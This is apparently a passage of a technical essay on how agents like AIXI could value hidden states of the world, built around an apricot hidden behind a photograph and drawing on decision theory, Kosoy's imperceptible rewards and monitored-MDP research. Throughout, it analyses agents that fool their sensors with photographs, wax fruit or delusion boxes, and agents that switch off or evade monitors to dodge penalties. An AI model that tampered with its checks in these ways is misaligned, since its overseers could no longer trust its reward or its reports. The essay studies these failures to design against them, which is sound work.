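With Solomonoff's weights, even the choice of programming language affects the utility function. Suppose two programs print the same readings, but only one has a real apricot behind the photograph. If the program with the apricot takes 10 bits on one universal computer and the other takes 13, the history is worth 8/9. On another computer the lengths might be reversed, making it worth 1/9. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that AIXI has no known invariance theorem, which would show that its behaviour doesn't depend much on this choice. Experience can make up for a poor choice of computer when predicting readings, but it can't change the relative weights of these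 two programs, because both print the same readings.

Hay noticed this difference in 2005. An agent tests its forecast of the next input at every step, so it can learn from its errors. It generally can't test $P(e \mid h)$, the probability of the thing it cares about given its history, because it can't observe that thing directly. The 0.1 in the apricot agent's utility function is a probability of this kind, and it isn't clear whether it still counts as a belief once it is part of what the agent values.

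## Is a belief about what no sensor will ever show a prediction or a value?

Suppose two agents each get 1 unit of utility if a real apricot is on the plate and lose 0.05 by choosing Place. They disagree only about $q$, the probability that somebody else has put an apricot on the plate behind the photograph. The first agent thinks $q$ is 0.1, and the second thinks it is 0.95.

| Agent | Probability of reading "apricot" after either action | Value of Place | Value of Picture | Choice |
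|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, $q = 0.1$ | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.1 | Place |
| Second, $q = 0.95$ | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.95 | Picture |

The agents choose differently, although they forecast the same readings and want the same thing. This looks like a counterexample to the valuation-only claim.

### The argument in four premises

1. The two agents give every reading the same probability after every action.
2. They have the same values.
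3. They choose different actions.
4. If the valuation-only claim is true, agents who agree about readings and have the same values make the same choices.

If all four premises are true, the valuation-only claim is false.

The first and third premises are arithmetic. The fourth needs some defence, because the claim compares a phenomenalist with a physicalist and both of these agents are physicalists. We can add a phenomenalist that forecasts "apricot" with probability 0.9 after either action and has the history utility worked out earlier, in which both Picture histories are worth 0.1. It chooses Place, like the first agent and unlike the second. According to the claim, only a difference in values can explain why the phenomenalist and the second agent choose differently. But the two physicalists have the same values, so the phenomenalist's values differ from the first agent's in the same way.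 Since the phenomenalist and the first agent still make the same choice, the explanation has to include $q$.

Counting a belief about the plate as a prediction doesn't save the claim. The two physicalists would then make different predictions, but the phenomenalist's predictions would also differ from theirs, because it makes none about plates.

That leaves the second premise. The defender can argue that $q$ is really part of what the agent values, because it is never tested against evidence. On this view, the 0.95 only makes the second agent keener to hang the photograph, and a stronger liking for hidden apricots would do the same.

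### Why choices don't separate beliefs from values

The defender can draw on a long-standing problem in decision theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring people's beliefs by the bets they would accept, and Leonard Savage built a full theory of choice on this idea in 1954. The method can fail if money matters more to a person in some circumstances than in others. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert who believes a certain candidate will win an election but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any winnings. Her bets are therefore a poor guide to what she expects.

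Economists call this state-dependent utility. Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage. Savage called it serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along", as Tsakas (2025) recounts in *Belief identification by proxy*.

The mathematics is short. An agent that maximizes expected utility values an option $f$ at $\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$, where $s$ ranges over the possible states of the world. Let $r$ be any other set of probabilities that doesn't rule out any of those states. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, writes the same total as

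$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s)) = \sum_s r(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{r(s)}\,u(f(s))\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is a new utility function that depends on the state as well as the result. An agent with probabilities $r$ and this new utility ranks every option exactly as the original agent does. Drèze (2018), in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences*, writes of probabilities and utilities that "only their products matter to decisions". Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, points out that someone who buys health insurance may think an injury is likely, or may think it is unlikely but would be very costly. The purchase fits both explanations equally well.

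### Turning 0.95 into 0.1

The same method can turn the second agent into one that agrees with the first about $q$. In this example, the two states are a plate that somebody else has stocked and one that nobody has stocked. Place clears the plate before adding its own apricot, so it succeeds 90% of the time in both states.

The second agent gives the stocked state a probability of 0.95. To lower this to 0.1, we multiply every utility in the stocked state by $0.95/0.1 = 9.5$. The probability of the unstocked state rises from 0.05 to 0.9, so we multiply every utility there by $0.05/0.9 = 1/18$.

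| | Stocked plate | Unstocked plate | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Second agent's probabilities** | 0.95 | 0.05 | |
| Place | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Picture | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| **Rescaled agent's probabilities** | 0.1 | 0.9 | |
| Place | 8.075 | 0.047 | 0.85 |
| Picture | 9.5 | 0 | 0.95 |

The rescaled agent has the first agent's belief about the plate and makes the second agent's choice. The rescaled agent and the second agent would give the same expected utility to Place, Picture and any other option whose result depended on whether the plate was stocked. The defender can therefore describe the disagreement between the original two agents as a difference in values, with $q = 0.1$ for both.

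We might separate the second agent from its rescaled version by asking each what it would do if the plate had a 50% chance of being stocked. The second agent would choose Place, because 0.85 is more than 0.5. The rescaled agent would value Picture at 4.75 and Place at about 4.06, so it would choose Picture. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use preferences of this kind to derive probabilities and utilities together. They require an agent's actual preferences to be consistent with those it would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. But *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that their system depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer. An answer to a hypothetical question is also not a choice, so the defender can still say that choices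 alone don't distinguish the two agents.

### Problems with the reply

Rescaling works just as well on beliefs that readings do test. Suppose the agent that values only the reading "apricot" thinks the photograph will stay up with probability 0.9. If we lower that probability to 0.5 and multiply the agent's utilities by 1.8 where the photograph stays up and by 0.2 where it slips, the agent will make the same choices. If this were enough to turn a belief into a value, ordinary forecasts would be values too, and it would mean very little to say that two reasoners make the same predictions and differ only in what they value.

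The defender therefore has to appeal to evidence as well as choices. Suppose the agent hangs the photograph on a hundred days and it stays up on ninety of them. A forecast of 0.9 has a total log loss of about 47 bits, while a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 100 bits. Readings can show that the second forecast is worse, but they can't score a value of $q$ this way. Choices aren't enough to determine $q$ either, because they reveal products of probability and utility.

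This argument is much better, but it shows only that an outsider may be unable to tell whether an agent's $q$ is 0.95 or 0.1. It doesn't show that the agent has no such belief, since the rescaled agent has its own belief about the hidden state.

The rescaled agent's values are also peculiar. It values an apricot 171 times as much if somebody else had stocked the plate as it does if nobody had, even after Place, when the agent has cleared the plate and supplied the apricot itself.

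If we rule out values like these, choices can reveal $q$. Drèze describes how to separate probabilities from utilities using either actions that change how likely the states are or new information about the states. His example is a sailor crossing from Bermuda to the Azores, who may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that brings down his mast. Taking on a volunteer crew would make losing the mast less likely, and waiting for tomorrow's forecast would change the probability of a storm. The sailor's preferences about these two options are enough to separate his probabilities from his utilities.

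Place and Picture already change the probability of an apricot. Suppose an apricot is worth $v$ to the agent however it got there, and that the agent can also buy a better version of Place that never fails. It will pay at most $0.1v$ for the improvement. For the second agent this is 0.1 units, so $v = 1$. We can then charge this agent for hanging the photograph. It will pay up to 0.1 units before it switches to Place, so Picture is worth 0.95 to it and $q = 0.95$. The first agent would hang the photograph only if we paid it at least 0.75 units, which gives $q = 0.1$.

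This calculation assumes that the value of an apricot doesn't depend on the agent's action. Drèze makes the same assumption when he proves that probabilities can be separated from utilities. The rescaled agent violates this assumption, because it values an apricot at 9.5 after Picture but only 1, on average, after Place. Baccelli remarks that such action-dependent utilities "do not seem to admit of any clear interpretation". He adds that ruling them out is still an assumption, and that decision theorists often leave it unstated.

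The problem also depends on how the agent makes decisions. Mononen calls the failure to separate beliefs from utilities a "knife-edge case" that results from the linearity of expected utility. Suppose an extremely cautious person judges every insurance contract by its worst outcome. If this person buys the amount of cover that makes injury and health equally good, we can infer from the purchase how the utilities in the two states compare. This method doesn't work for the agents in the apricot example, because they maximize expected utility, as AIXI does.

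### Where hidden-state beliefs come from

A more direct objection to the defender is that an agent forms its belief about the plate the same way it forms its other beliefs. Suppose the second agent has watched 200 other plates in the building and seen apricots on 190 of them. It concludes that a fruit seller stocks 95% of the plates. This rule predicts what the camera shows, and it also applies to the plate behind the photograph.

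To give the hidden plate a probability of 0.1, the agent would need a rule with an exception for plates behind photographs. If the exception takes 10 more bits to write down, that rule starts with 1/1024 of the simpler rule's weight. If these were the only two rules, the agent's $q$ would be about 0.949, and its liking for apricots would play no part in the calculation.

The defender can answer that we have grounds to trust simplicity only for predicting readings. Solomonoff's method has a guarantee about total log loss, but it covers only the sequence the agent predicts, not the plates it never sees. This seems to me the hardest point for the defender's critics to answer. A preference for the rule without an exception may be reasonable, but it will never make the agent's predictions of the readings more accurate.

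However, a belief that no reading will test still differs from a taste, because it determines what the agent would expect from a new sensor. Suppose somebody installs a scale under the plate before the agent acts. The scale reports a weight with probability 0.9 if the plate is stocked and 0.1 if it is bare. Because the two agents disagree about whether the plate is stocked, they now predict different readings. The second agent expects the scale to report a weight with probability $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$, and the first with probability 0.18.

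If the scale reports no weight, the second agent's $q$ falls to about 0.68. Picture is then worth less than Place, so the agent changes its choice, even though it wants an apricot on the plate just as much as before.

This would be a decisive way to separate beliefs from values if the rescaled agent behaved differently, but it doesn't:

| Agent | $q$ before the report | $q$ after "no weight" | Value of Place | Value of Picture | Choice |
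|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.68 | Place |
| Rescaled | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.145 | 0.116 | Place |

Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, proves that this always happens in Savage's framework. Both agents use Bayes' rule, keep their utilities fixed, and have the same preferences after every possible observation. So we can't tell which $q$ an agent started with from seeing it revise its choice.

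But it does show that some part of each agent responds to evidence about the plate. The defender can choose between a description with $q = 0.95$ and one with $q = 0.1$, but in either one the agent has a probability for the hidden state and updates it. The defender could remove this probability by giving the agent only the four-number history utility. But that function has no values for histories that include a scale reading, and somebody would need a $q$ to calculate them.

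Tsakas proposes a way to recover the original belief using what he calls a proxy, an event that is connected to the state but that the agent doesn't care about once the state is known. In his example, a woman's husband is paralysed, and the researcher wants to know how likely she thinks he is to recover. Her bets on his recovery are unreliable because money would matter more to her if he recovered. But the husband is in a drug trial, with a 50% chance of receiving the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he received, so her bets about the drug are reliable.

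Suppose her bets show that she would think it 80% likely that he had received the drug if he recovered, and 40% likely if he didn't. If $x$ is her overall probability of recovery, then $0.8x + 0.4(1 - x) = 0.5$, which gives $x = 0.25$. By Bayes' rule, her probability of recovery on the placebo is $0.2 \times 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.1$.

To settle these bets, somebody has to find out whether the husband recovers. In the original apricot example, nobody ever looks at the plate, so we couldn't use a proxy in the same way. The method shows what the belief would look like to a researcher with more access than the example allows.

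The difference between beliefs and values also matters to anyone who wants to change what an agent does. Mononen gives the example of a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. It should give people information if they think only reckless drivers have accidents, but redesign the belts if people find them uncomfortable. Similarly, showing the second agent an empty plate would stop it from hanging the photograph, but an agent that cared only about the camera's reading would hang it anyway.

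A hidden-state belief is therefore a belief about the world that has no consequences for what the agent's sensors will show. It is neither a prediction of the agent's observations nor a value, so the valuation-only claim, as stated, does not allow for it. A defender of the claim can count an agent's probabilities for hidden states among its values, but the claim then becomes much less informative, because "value" covers everything that affects choices without affecting forecasts.

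### Models selected for predicting readings

Even if $q$ is a belief, it may be unreliable. The fruit-seller example assumed that the agent had found the true rule, but an agent no more complex than its environment may find only approximations. The commenter who raised this difficulty with Mennen's proposal accepted that it would work for an agent vastly more powerful than its environment. Any other agent applies its utility function to the states of models it selected for predicting its readings, not for getting utilities right, and never to the true state of the world.

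Suppose the agent has two approximate models. Model A gives each actual reading a probability of 0.91, but it treats every hidden plate as stocked. Model B gives each reading a probability of 0.90 and is right about the plates. After a thousand readings, Bayes' rule has multiplied the odds in favour of model A by $(0.91/0.90)^{1000}$, or about 63,000. An agent that wants apricots would do better with model B, but the readings shift its belief towards model A.

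The commenter thinks a designer skips the difficult part of the problem by assuming that a model with nearly correct readings will also have nearly correct utilities. This assumption is plausible for a plate that the camera usually sees, because a model that is wrong about the plate will soon make bad forecasts. It is much less plausible for a plate that is always behind a photograph.

Finding the plate inside the agent's model is a separate difficulty, which Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* illustrates with diamonds. A designer could find the plate in model A perfectly and still get the wrong answer from the model.

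The commenter's objection is awkward for the defender too, because if $q$ were only part of the agent's values, model A couldn't be wrong about it.

### Why more readings don't help

No data can change the odds between two hypotheses that make exactly the same forecasts, because both always give the data the same probability. If model B made better forecasts than model A, more data would eventually favour B. Theorems about different priors converging don't change this, because they concern forecasts of observations.

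The agent can still become much more confident about the hidden plate as it collects data. Suppose it hangs a photograph over the lens every day and considers three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Chance that the photograph stays up each day | Starting probability | Probability after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tape, stocked plate | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Good tape, bare plate | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
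| Bad tape, bare plate | 0.5 | 0.80 | almost 0 |

The photograph stays up on ninety of the hundred days, which almost rules out bad tape. The agent's probability that the plate is stocked rises from 0.19 to 0.95, but only because of what it has learned about the tape. Given good tape, the odds of a stocked plate over a bare one were 19 to 1 before the first reading and are still 19 to 1 after the last. If those odds are wrong, more of these readings won't correct them. The designer would have to change the prior or give the agent a way to look at the plate.

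## Could an agent value the world through what it would have observed?

An agent that values only the readings it takes hangs the photograph, but an agent could instead value a reading that it may never take. Suppose it has a hand as well as a camera, and can reach behind the photograph to feel what is on the plate. Its designers give it 1 unit of utility if feeling the plate would produce the reading "apricot", whether or not it ever reaches out. The agent still values readings, so a phenomenalist can hold this value.

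### Objects as possible experience

John Stuart Mill, in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), defined matter as a permanent possibility of sensation. If he saw a sheet of white paper and then left the room, he still believed the paper existed. On his account, this meant believing that he would see it again if he went back. He thought Calcutta existed in the same sense for somebody who wasn't there.

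C. I. Lewis, in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), made the idea more exact by holding that a statement about an object implies an unlimited number of conditionals about experience. For example, the statement that there is a doorknob in front of you implies that if you seem to see a doorknob and seem to reach for it, then in all probability you will seem to feel it. This conditional is only about how things seem, so you can test it without first settling what is really there.

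For the apricot example, the agent needs a hypothesis that covers the extra action. Assume for now that the hand is never wrong:

| Action | Chance that the camera reports "apricot" | Chance that feeling the plate would give "apricot" |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Picture | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The agent values Place at 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 and Picture at 0.1, so it chooses Place. Its hypothesis never mentions a plate.

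This is better than the history utility that gave the same choice, because the 0.1 is now a forecast that the agent can correct by reaching out now and then, rather than a number built into the function. If a fruit seller starts stocking the plate nine days in ten, the forecast rises to 0.9 and the agent hangs the picture, as an agent that valued the apricot itself would.

The agent must have the hand, though, even if it rarely uses it. A phenomenalist hypothesis predicts observations only for actions the agent can take, so an agent without a hand has no prediction of what it would feel with one.

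### Chisholm's objection

Roderick Chisholm argued against Lewis's account in "The Problem of Empiricism" (1948). His argument relies on the rule that if a statement $P$ implies $T$, then $P$ together with any further statement $S$ also implies $T$. Let $P$ be "there is a doorknob in front of me", and let $T$ be Lewis's conditional about seeming to reach and then feeling. Let $S$ be "I can't move my limbs, but I suffer from delusions in which I seem to move them and never feel any contact". $P$ and $S$ could both be true, and $T$ would then be false, so $P$ doesn't imply $T$.

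The obvious repair is to add that the observer is in a normal condition and that nothing interferes between observer and object. These conditions refer to physical things, such as working nerves, ordinary light and an unobstructed hand, and the phenomenalist had promised to replace statements about physical things with statements about experience.

A tampered inspection has the same structure. If somebody has numbed the agent's hand, there can be an apricot on the plate although feeling it would give no such reading. Tampering can also produce the reading without the apricot. Suppose the agent has a third action, Wax, which clears the plate and puts a wax apricot on it. The wax feels right 95% of the time, and the action costs 0.01 units:

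| Action | Value if the agent wants an apricot on the plate | Value if it wants the reading that feeling would give |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Picture | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wax | −0.01 | 0.94 |

The agent that values the possible reading chooses Wax. It has an incentive to fool the hand rather than the camera, even though it may never use the hand.

### When every check has a fake

The designers could add a second check, such as cutting the fruit open, and give the agent its unit only if both checks would succeed. Somebody could then make a fake with flesh and a stone inside. A third check might test the hand by having it feel a pebble, but a sufficiently sophisticated glove would transmit the feel of pebbles correctly and the feel of plates falsely. Each added check needs a further condition specifying when that check is reliable.

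This regress might end in practice, because faking takes effort. Suppose that guaranteeing a fake passes any one check lowers its value by 0.01. A fake that passes $n$ checks is worth $1 - 0.01n$, while Place is worth 0.85 however many checks there are, because a real apricot passes them all. The fake is better up to 14 checks, the two tie at 15, and from 16 onwards the agent supplies real fruit. A phenomenalist can add that an object that passed every possible check would be an apricot.

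The calculation assumes that the agent has to fake each check separately. With Ring and Orseau's delusion box, a single program can fake sixteen checks as easily as one. The designers could respond by valuing what the agent would feel if it first set the box to leave its readings unchanged. The phenomenalist can express this condition too, since setting the box is one of the agent's actions.

That works for tampering that the agent can undo, but not for a card it has glued on permanently or for tampering by somebody else. The designers also have to know which setting leaves the readings unaltered, and they learn this by studying the box rather than the agent's readings.

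### Lewis's reply

Lewis answered in "Professor Chisholm and Empiricism", published the same year. He pointed out that his conditionals are about what would happen "in all probability", and that probabilities don't follow the rule Chisholm used. The probability of feeling an apricot might be 0.99 relative to "there is an apricot on the plate" and 0 relative to "there is an apricot on the plate and my hand is numb". Both probabilities can be correct, so the second doesn't refute the first.

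This seems logically right, and it protects Lewis's account of how experience supports beliefs, but it is less useful for giving an agent a goal. The 0.99 is high because numb hands and wax fruit are rare when nobody has a reason to produce them. An agent that gets utility from the possible reading has such a reason, and by choosing Wax it makes the unusual condition certain.

The reply also doesn't explain where the 0.99 comes from. Estimating it requires distinguishing the occasions when the hand failed from those when there was no apricot. Further experience can sometimes distinguish them, for example if the hand also fails to feel a table that the camera shows. But the probability then depends on a whole set of possible experiences, so no single conditional can replace the claim that there is an apricot.

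### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a mathematical counterpart of this view. The agent never perceives its reward, but it can estimate the reward at any moment by an experiment, which may lose it some reward. Kosoy imagines a machine whose goal is to make paperclips inside a closed box. It uses levers on the outside to shape scrap metal, and it can open a shutter to look in. But this makes the machinery inside move chaotically and ruins whatever is there, so the machine has to leave most of its paperclips unseen.

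Making the reward depend on an arbitrary hidden state doesn't work, as Kosoy shows with a small example. The agent has two levers and always gets the same reading. The starting state is worth ½. In one world the left lever leads to a reward of 1 and the right lever to 0, and in the other world the rewards are swapped. The best policy therefore differs between the worlds, but no reading can help the agent tell which world it is in.

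The example also shows a drawback of replacing a hidden reward with its average given the history, as Heinisch did. The replacement keeps the expected utility of every policy the same, but it hides the agent's regret. Suppose the two worlds are equally likely and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The agent expects a total of 5, while an agent that knew the true world would get 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. After the replacement, every step is worth ½ whatever either agent does, and the regret disappears.

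Kosoy's solution is to attach rewards to instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies only the probability of every future observation under every course of action.

Suppose an agent will make one observation, either by feeling the plate or by looking through the camera, and the result will be "apricot" or "blank". Its instrumental state is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the probability of "apricot" if it feels and $y$ is the probability if it looks. The possible states form a square. If the agent values what it would observe by feeling the plate, its reward is $x$.

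An instrumental reward function $R$ has to be continuous, which means roughly that differences in the distant future can't matter much. It also has to be affine, so that for any two instrumental states $\mu$ and $\nu$ and any probability $p$,

$$R(p\mu + (1-p)\nu) = p\,R(\mu) + (1-p)\,R(\nu)$$

A reward of $x^2$ breaks this rule. It would give 0.25 to a state in which feeling the plate gives "apricot" half the time. But no observation can distinguish that state from a fair coin toss between $x = 1$ and $x = 0$, which would be worth 0.5 on average.

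There is a second way to define the same functions. Let $\pi$ be an experiment, a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, and let $r$ give a bounded score to each history $h$ it might produce. The reward is the expected score:

$$R(\mu) = E_{h \sim \mu\pi}[r(h)]$$

Kosoy proves that the two definitions are equivalent. Every experiment with a bounded score gives a continuous affine function, and every continuous affine function with values between 0 and 1 comes from some experiment with scores between −2 and 2. If the reward is $x$, the experiment is to feel the plate once and score 1 for "apricot". If the reward is $(x + y)/2$, the agent can toss a coin to decide whether to feel or look. The score from a single run may differ from the reward, but the average score equals it.

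This is close to Lewis's account, with $\pi$ as the "if" clause of the conditional and $r$ as the value of what follows. It also has Chisholm's problem. The reward of a tampered state is whatever the experiment would score in that state, so if the experiment is to feel the fruit once, a wax apricot gets a reward of 0.95.

A better experiment could cut the fruit open, and an instrumental reward can penalise any fake that some course of action would expose. But choosing the experiment is difficult. Kosoy suggests starting from a reward defined on one model of the world and extending it to all instrumental states, perhaps by picking the shortest program for $\pi$ and $r$ that agrees with the original. If the original model contains no wax fruit, "feel" and "feel, then cut" agree on every state in it. The shorter program is probably "feel", a test that wax fruit passes. Kosoy leaves how to specify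 these functions to future research.

### A guarantee, and its conditions

An agent with an instrumental reward can learn to do well. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of each step relative to the one before, and let $\mathcal{R}(\gamma)$ be the agent's regret, scaled so that it is an average per step. Kosoy proves that there is a constant $C$, the same for every problem, and a family of policies for which

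$$\limsup_{\gamma \to 1} \frac{\mathcal{R}(\gamma)}{\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})(D_{\text{MB}} + 1)(D_{\text{RVO}} + 1)(1 - \gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}} \le C$$

Here $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest expected duration of the experiment, $\tau$ measures how much an agent can lose by being in a bad state, and the two dimensions $D$ measure how varied the possible reward functions are. If all of these are finite, the average regret goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient. The policies in the proof alternate between ordinary episodes and interludes in which the agent runs its experiment.

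The interludes slow the agent down. Raising $\gamma$ from $0.999$ to $0.999999$ lengthens the agent's horizon about a thousandfold but reduces this bound only about eightfold. When an agent perceives its reward directly, the cube root in the bound becomes a square root, and the same change would reduce the bound about 22-fold.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and no traps, which are mistakes the agent can't recover from. It also assumes that the agent always sees which state it is in and doesn't know only what that state signifies. Kosoy's example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which ball is gold, but it has to experiment to find out whether gold is heavier. The case of the apricot behind a photograph doesn't meet this condition, because the agent can't see whether the plate is stocked. Kosoy planned to discuss hidden states in a later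 essay.

The theorem lets the reward depend on the visible state as well as the instrumental one. Kosoy is wary of letting it depend on the whole history, because for any policy and any prior, it is easy to construct such a reward that makes the policy optimal.

### What no experiment can express

If two worlds are indistinguishable under every policy, they are the same instrumental state, so every instrumental reward function gives them the same value. Kosoy compares caring about such a difference to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence changes nothing anybody could observe. But the difference can be ordinary. In the original apricot example, the agent has no hand, so a stocked plate and an empty one behind the photograph are the same instrumental state, and the agent can't prefer one to the other until somebody gives it a way to check.

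The agent's own death causes a less obvious gap. Later in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy considers a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. One way to represent the robot's death is a special observation that it receives forever afterwards. All deaths then lead to the same instrumental state and have the same reward, so the robot can't prefer a death that saves the person to one that doesn't.

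A simplicity prior might let the robot continue as a "ghost" that still receives a camera's view of the room but can't affect it. The value of its death could then depend on who survived. Kosoy thinks this is too fragile to guarantee reasonable behaviour. Allowing rewards that no experiment can reach would easily solve the problem of self-sacrifice but give up the guarantee that the agent can learn.

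Mill has less trouble here, since he thought that Calcutta would still exist if everybody in it were struck dead. His possibilities of sensation belong to anybody who might go and look, whereas an instrumental state covers only what one agent would observe through its own actions.

### Rewards that a monitor can hide

Other research keeps the reward hidden and studies what the agent can do about it. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. It adds a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward. At each step the agent receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means the monitor reported nothing. The agent's goal is to maximise the true reward, reported or not, plus any reward or penalty from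 the monitoring itself.

In their example, a household robot spills water while its owner is out. The spill is just as bad as it would have been with the owner at home, and the robot shouldn't conclude that it can avoid a penalty by damaging the sensors.

Simple learning rules fail here. Parisi and colleagues used a grid of nine squares with a reward of 1 at the goal and −10 on penalty squares, and they subtracted 0.2 for each monitored step. An agent that treats ⊥ as 0 walks across the penalty squares with the monitor off, then turns it on when it reaches the goal. An agent that does not learn from unreported steps ends up always seeking monitoring. A better method stores the average reported reward for each state and action and uses it whenever no report arrives.

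With that method, the agent can learn to prefer outcomes it doesn't observe. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a button turns on a monitor that shows the agent its reward but carries a penalty. The best policy is to leave the monitor off and go straight to the rewarding square, even though the agent never sees the reward it collects there.

Parisi and colleagues prove that some algorithm converges to an optimal policy under three conditions. The agent can always get from any state to any other, every reward will eventually be reported if the agent explores forever, and the monitor is truthful, meaning it reports either the real reward or nothing. The last condition rules out the photograph and the wax apricot, since both produce a false report instead of none.

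### When the problem is unsolvable

If the monitor never reports some reward, the agent can't distinguish its own world from others that differ only in that reward. The problem is unsolvable when no single policy is best in all of those worlds. An unreported reward doesn't always make the problem unsolvable, because the agent loses nothing by not knowing the reward for an action that could never be the best one.

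*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a minimax rule for unsolvable problems. The agent assumes the lowest possible value for every reward it can never see, and does as well as it can in that worst case. In the paper's illustration, going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never see what happens on the left, so it takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

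In the apricot example, this rule needs no belief about the plate. If nobody ever reports the reward after Picture, the agent treats that reward as 0 and chooses Place. It chooses Place even when a fruit seller stocks 95% of plates, in which case it gives up 0.1 units on average.

An agent can't tell at the start whether a reward is impossible to see or only hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore looks for unreported rewards in some episodes and acts on its pessimistic estimates in others. They prove that, with high probability, it comes close to the minimax policy on all but a limited number of steps. The limit is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero chance of a report.

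They compared the algorithm with the best earlier one on 48 benchmarks. It did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. In a separate test, some squares had a reward of −10 that the monitor never reported. The new algorithm learned to avoid them, while the older one kept visiting them because it never revised its random initial guesses. This test favored pessimism, since the hidden squares had the worst reward available.

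### Guessing the rewards that nobody reports

A person who knows that watering the plants in one room is good will usually water the plants next door without asking. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested whether a neural network would do the same. A simulated robot moves around a 10 × 10 grid with eight plants. It gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one and −0.2 for watering the floor. One network learns to predict rewards from the steps where the monitor reports them, and a second learns to act on those predictions.

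In one experiment, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable, because watering plants on the right could be good or bad and no report will show which. The robot still watered plants properly on both sides. Over ten runs, the squared error of its reward predictions on the unmonitored side was 1.004 ± 0.013 times the error on the monitored side.

The robot succeeded because the plants on the right were like those on the left. The researchers then put four cacti on the unmonitored side, where watering one counts as −1. The cacti had a different code in the robot's input, but the robot watered them about as often as ordinary plants.

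Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralization and report an error ratio of about 2 billion. That figure means little by itself because its margin of error is more than 30,000 times as large. The ratio's denominator is the error on the monitored side, which approaches zero as training continues, so the ratio can keep growing even if the robot's mistake about cacti stays the same. How often the robot watered the cacti is much clearer evidence.

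For a more cautious robot, they trained 500 reward networks from different random starting points. They then repeatedly drew ten of the networks and improved the policy against the average of the most pessimistic ones. This time the robot could learn about cacti on the monitored side, but the other side also contained five kinds of unfamiliar plant. The table gives waterings per episode, including those for the unfamiliar kind that the original robot watered most:

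| Plant | One network | All ten | Worst five of ten | Worst one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, monitored side | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, unmonitored side | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Unfamiliar, unmonitored side | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

The cautious policies water the unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often, without neglecting the ordinary ones. About 85% of the reduction already appears when the policy averages all ten networks with no pessimism. The starting figure of 4.01 is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02.

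The networks disagreed more about unfamiliar plants than about familiar ones, and the cautious policy relies on that disagreement. The policy offers less protection if all the networks make the same mistake, as they might with a wax apricot that looks exactly like the real ones they trained on. It would also leave an unfamiliar plant on the unmonitored side dry even if the plant needed water, and the robot would never receive a report of it.

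## Does tampering also make the two approaches predict differently?

The phenomenalist and the physicalists agreed about apricots because we gave them matching forecasts. If each started from its own measure of simplicity, their first forecasts would differ. They would then need experience to bring their forecasts into agreement, both about tampering and about ordinary actions.

### Why the forecasts should converge

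Let $x$ be the whole sequence of readings an agent receives, given the actions it took. Let $P(x)$ be the phenomenalist's probability for that sequence and $Q(x)$ the physicalist's. Suppose the phenomenalist's prior includes the physicalist's predictor as one hypothesis among many, and this hypothesis takes $c$ bits to write down. Its starting weight is $2^{-c}$, so

$$P(x) \ge 2^{-c}\,Q(x), \quad \text{and therefore} \quad -\log_2 P(x) \le -\log_2 Q(x) + c$$

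This is the guarantee about total log loss that Sterkenburg proves for mixtures, applied to one rival. If the physicalist's prior also includes the phenomenalist's predictor with the same weight, the inequality holds in the other direction too, so the two total losses never differ by more than $c$ bits.

For the robot with the one-pixel camera, the physicalist's best hypothesis describes the room and the laws of light. The phenomenalist can use the same description, but needs an extra instruction, called a bridge rule, that finds the current in the photocell and prints it. Suppose this rule adds 1,000 bits to the phenomenalist's hypothesis and none to the physicalist's. The phenomenalist's total prediction loss is then at most about 1,000 bits higher over its whole life, which averages to about a thousandth of a bit per reading over a million readings.

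The bound limits the total, but the loss need not be spread evenly. Suppose the physicalist is certain of each reading that arrives:

| Phenomenalist's probability for the reading | Loss per reading | Readings needed to lose 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
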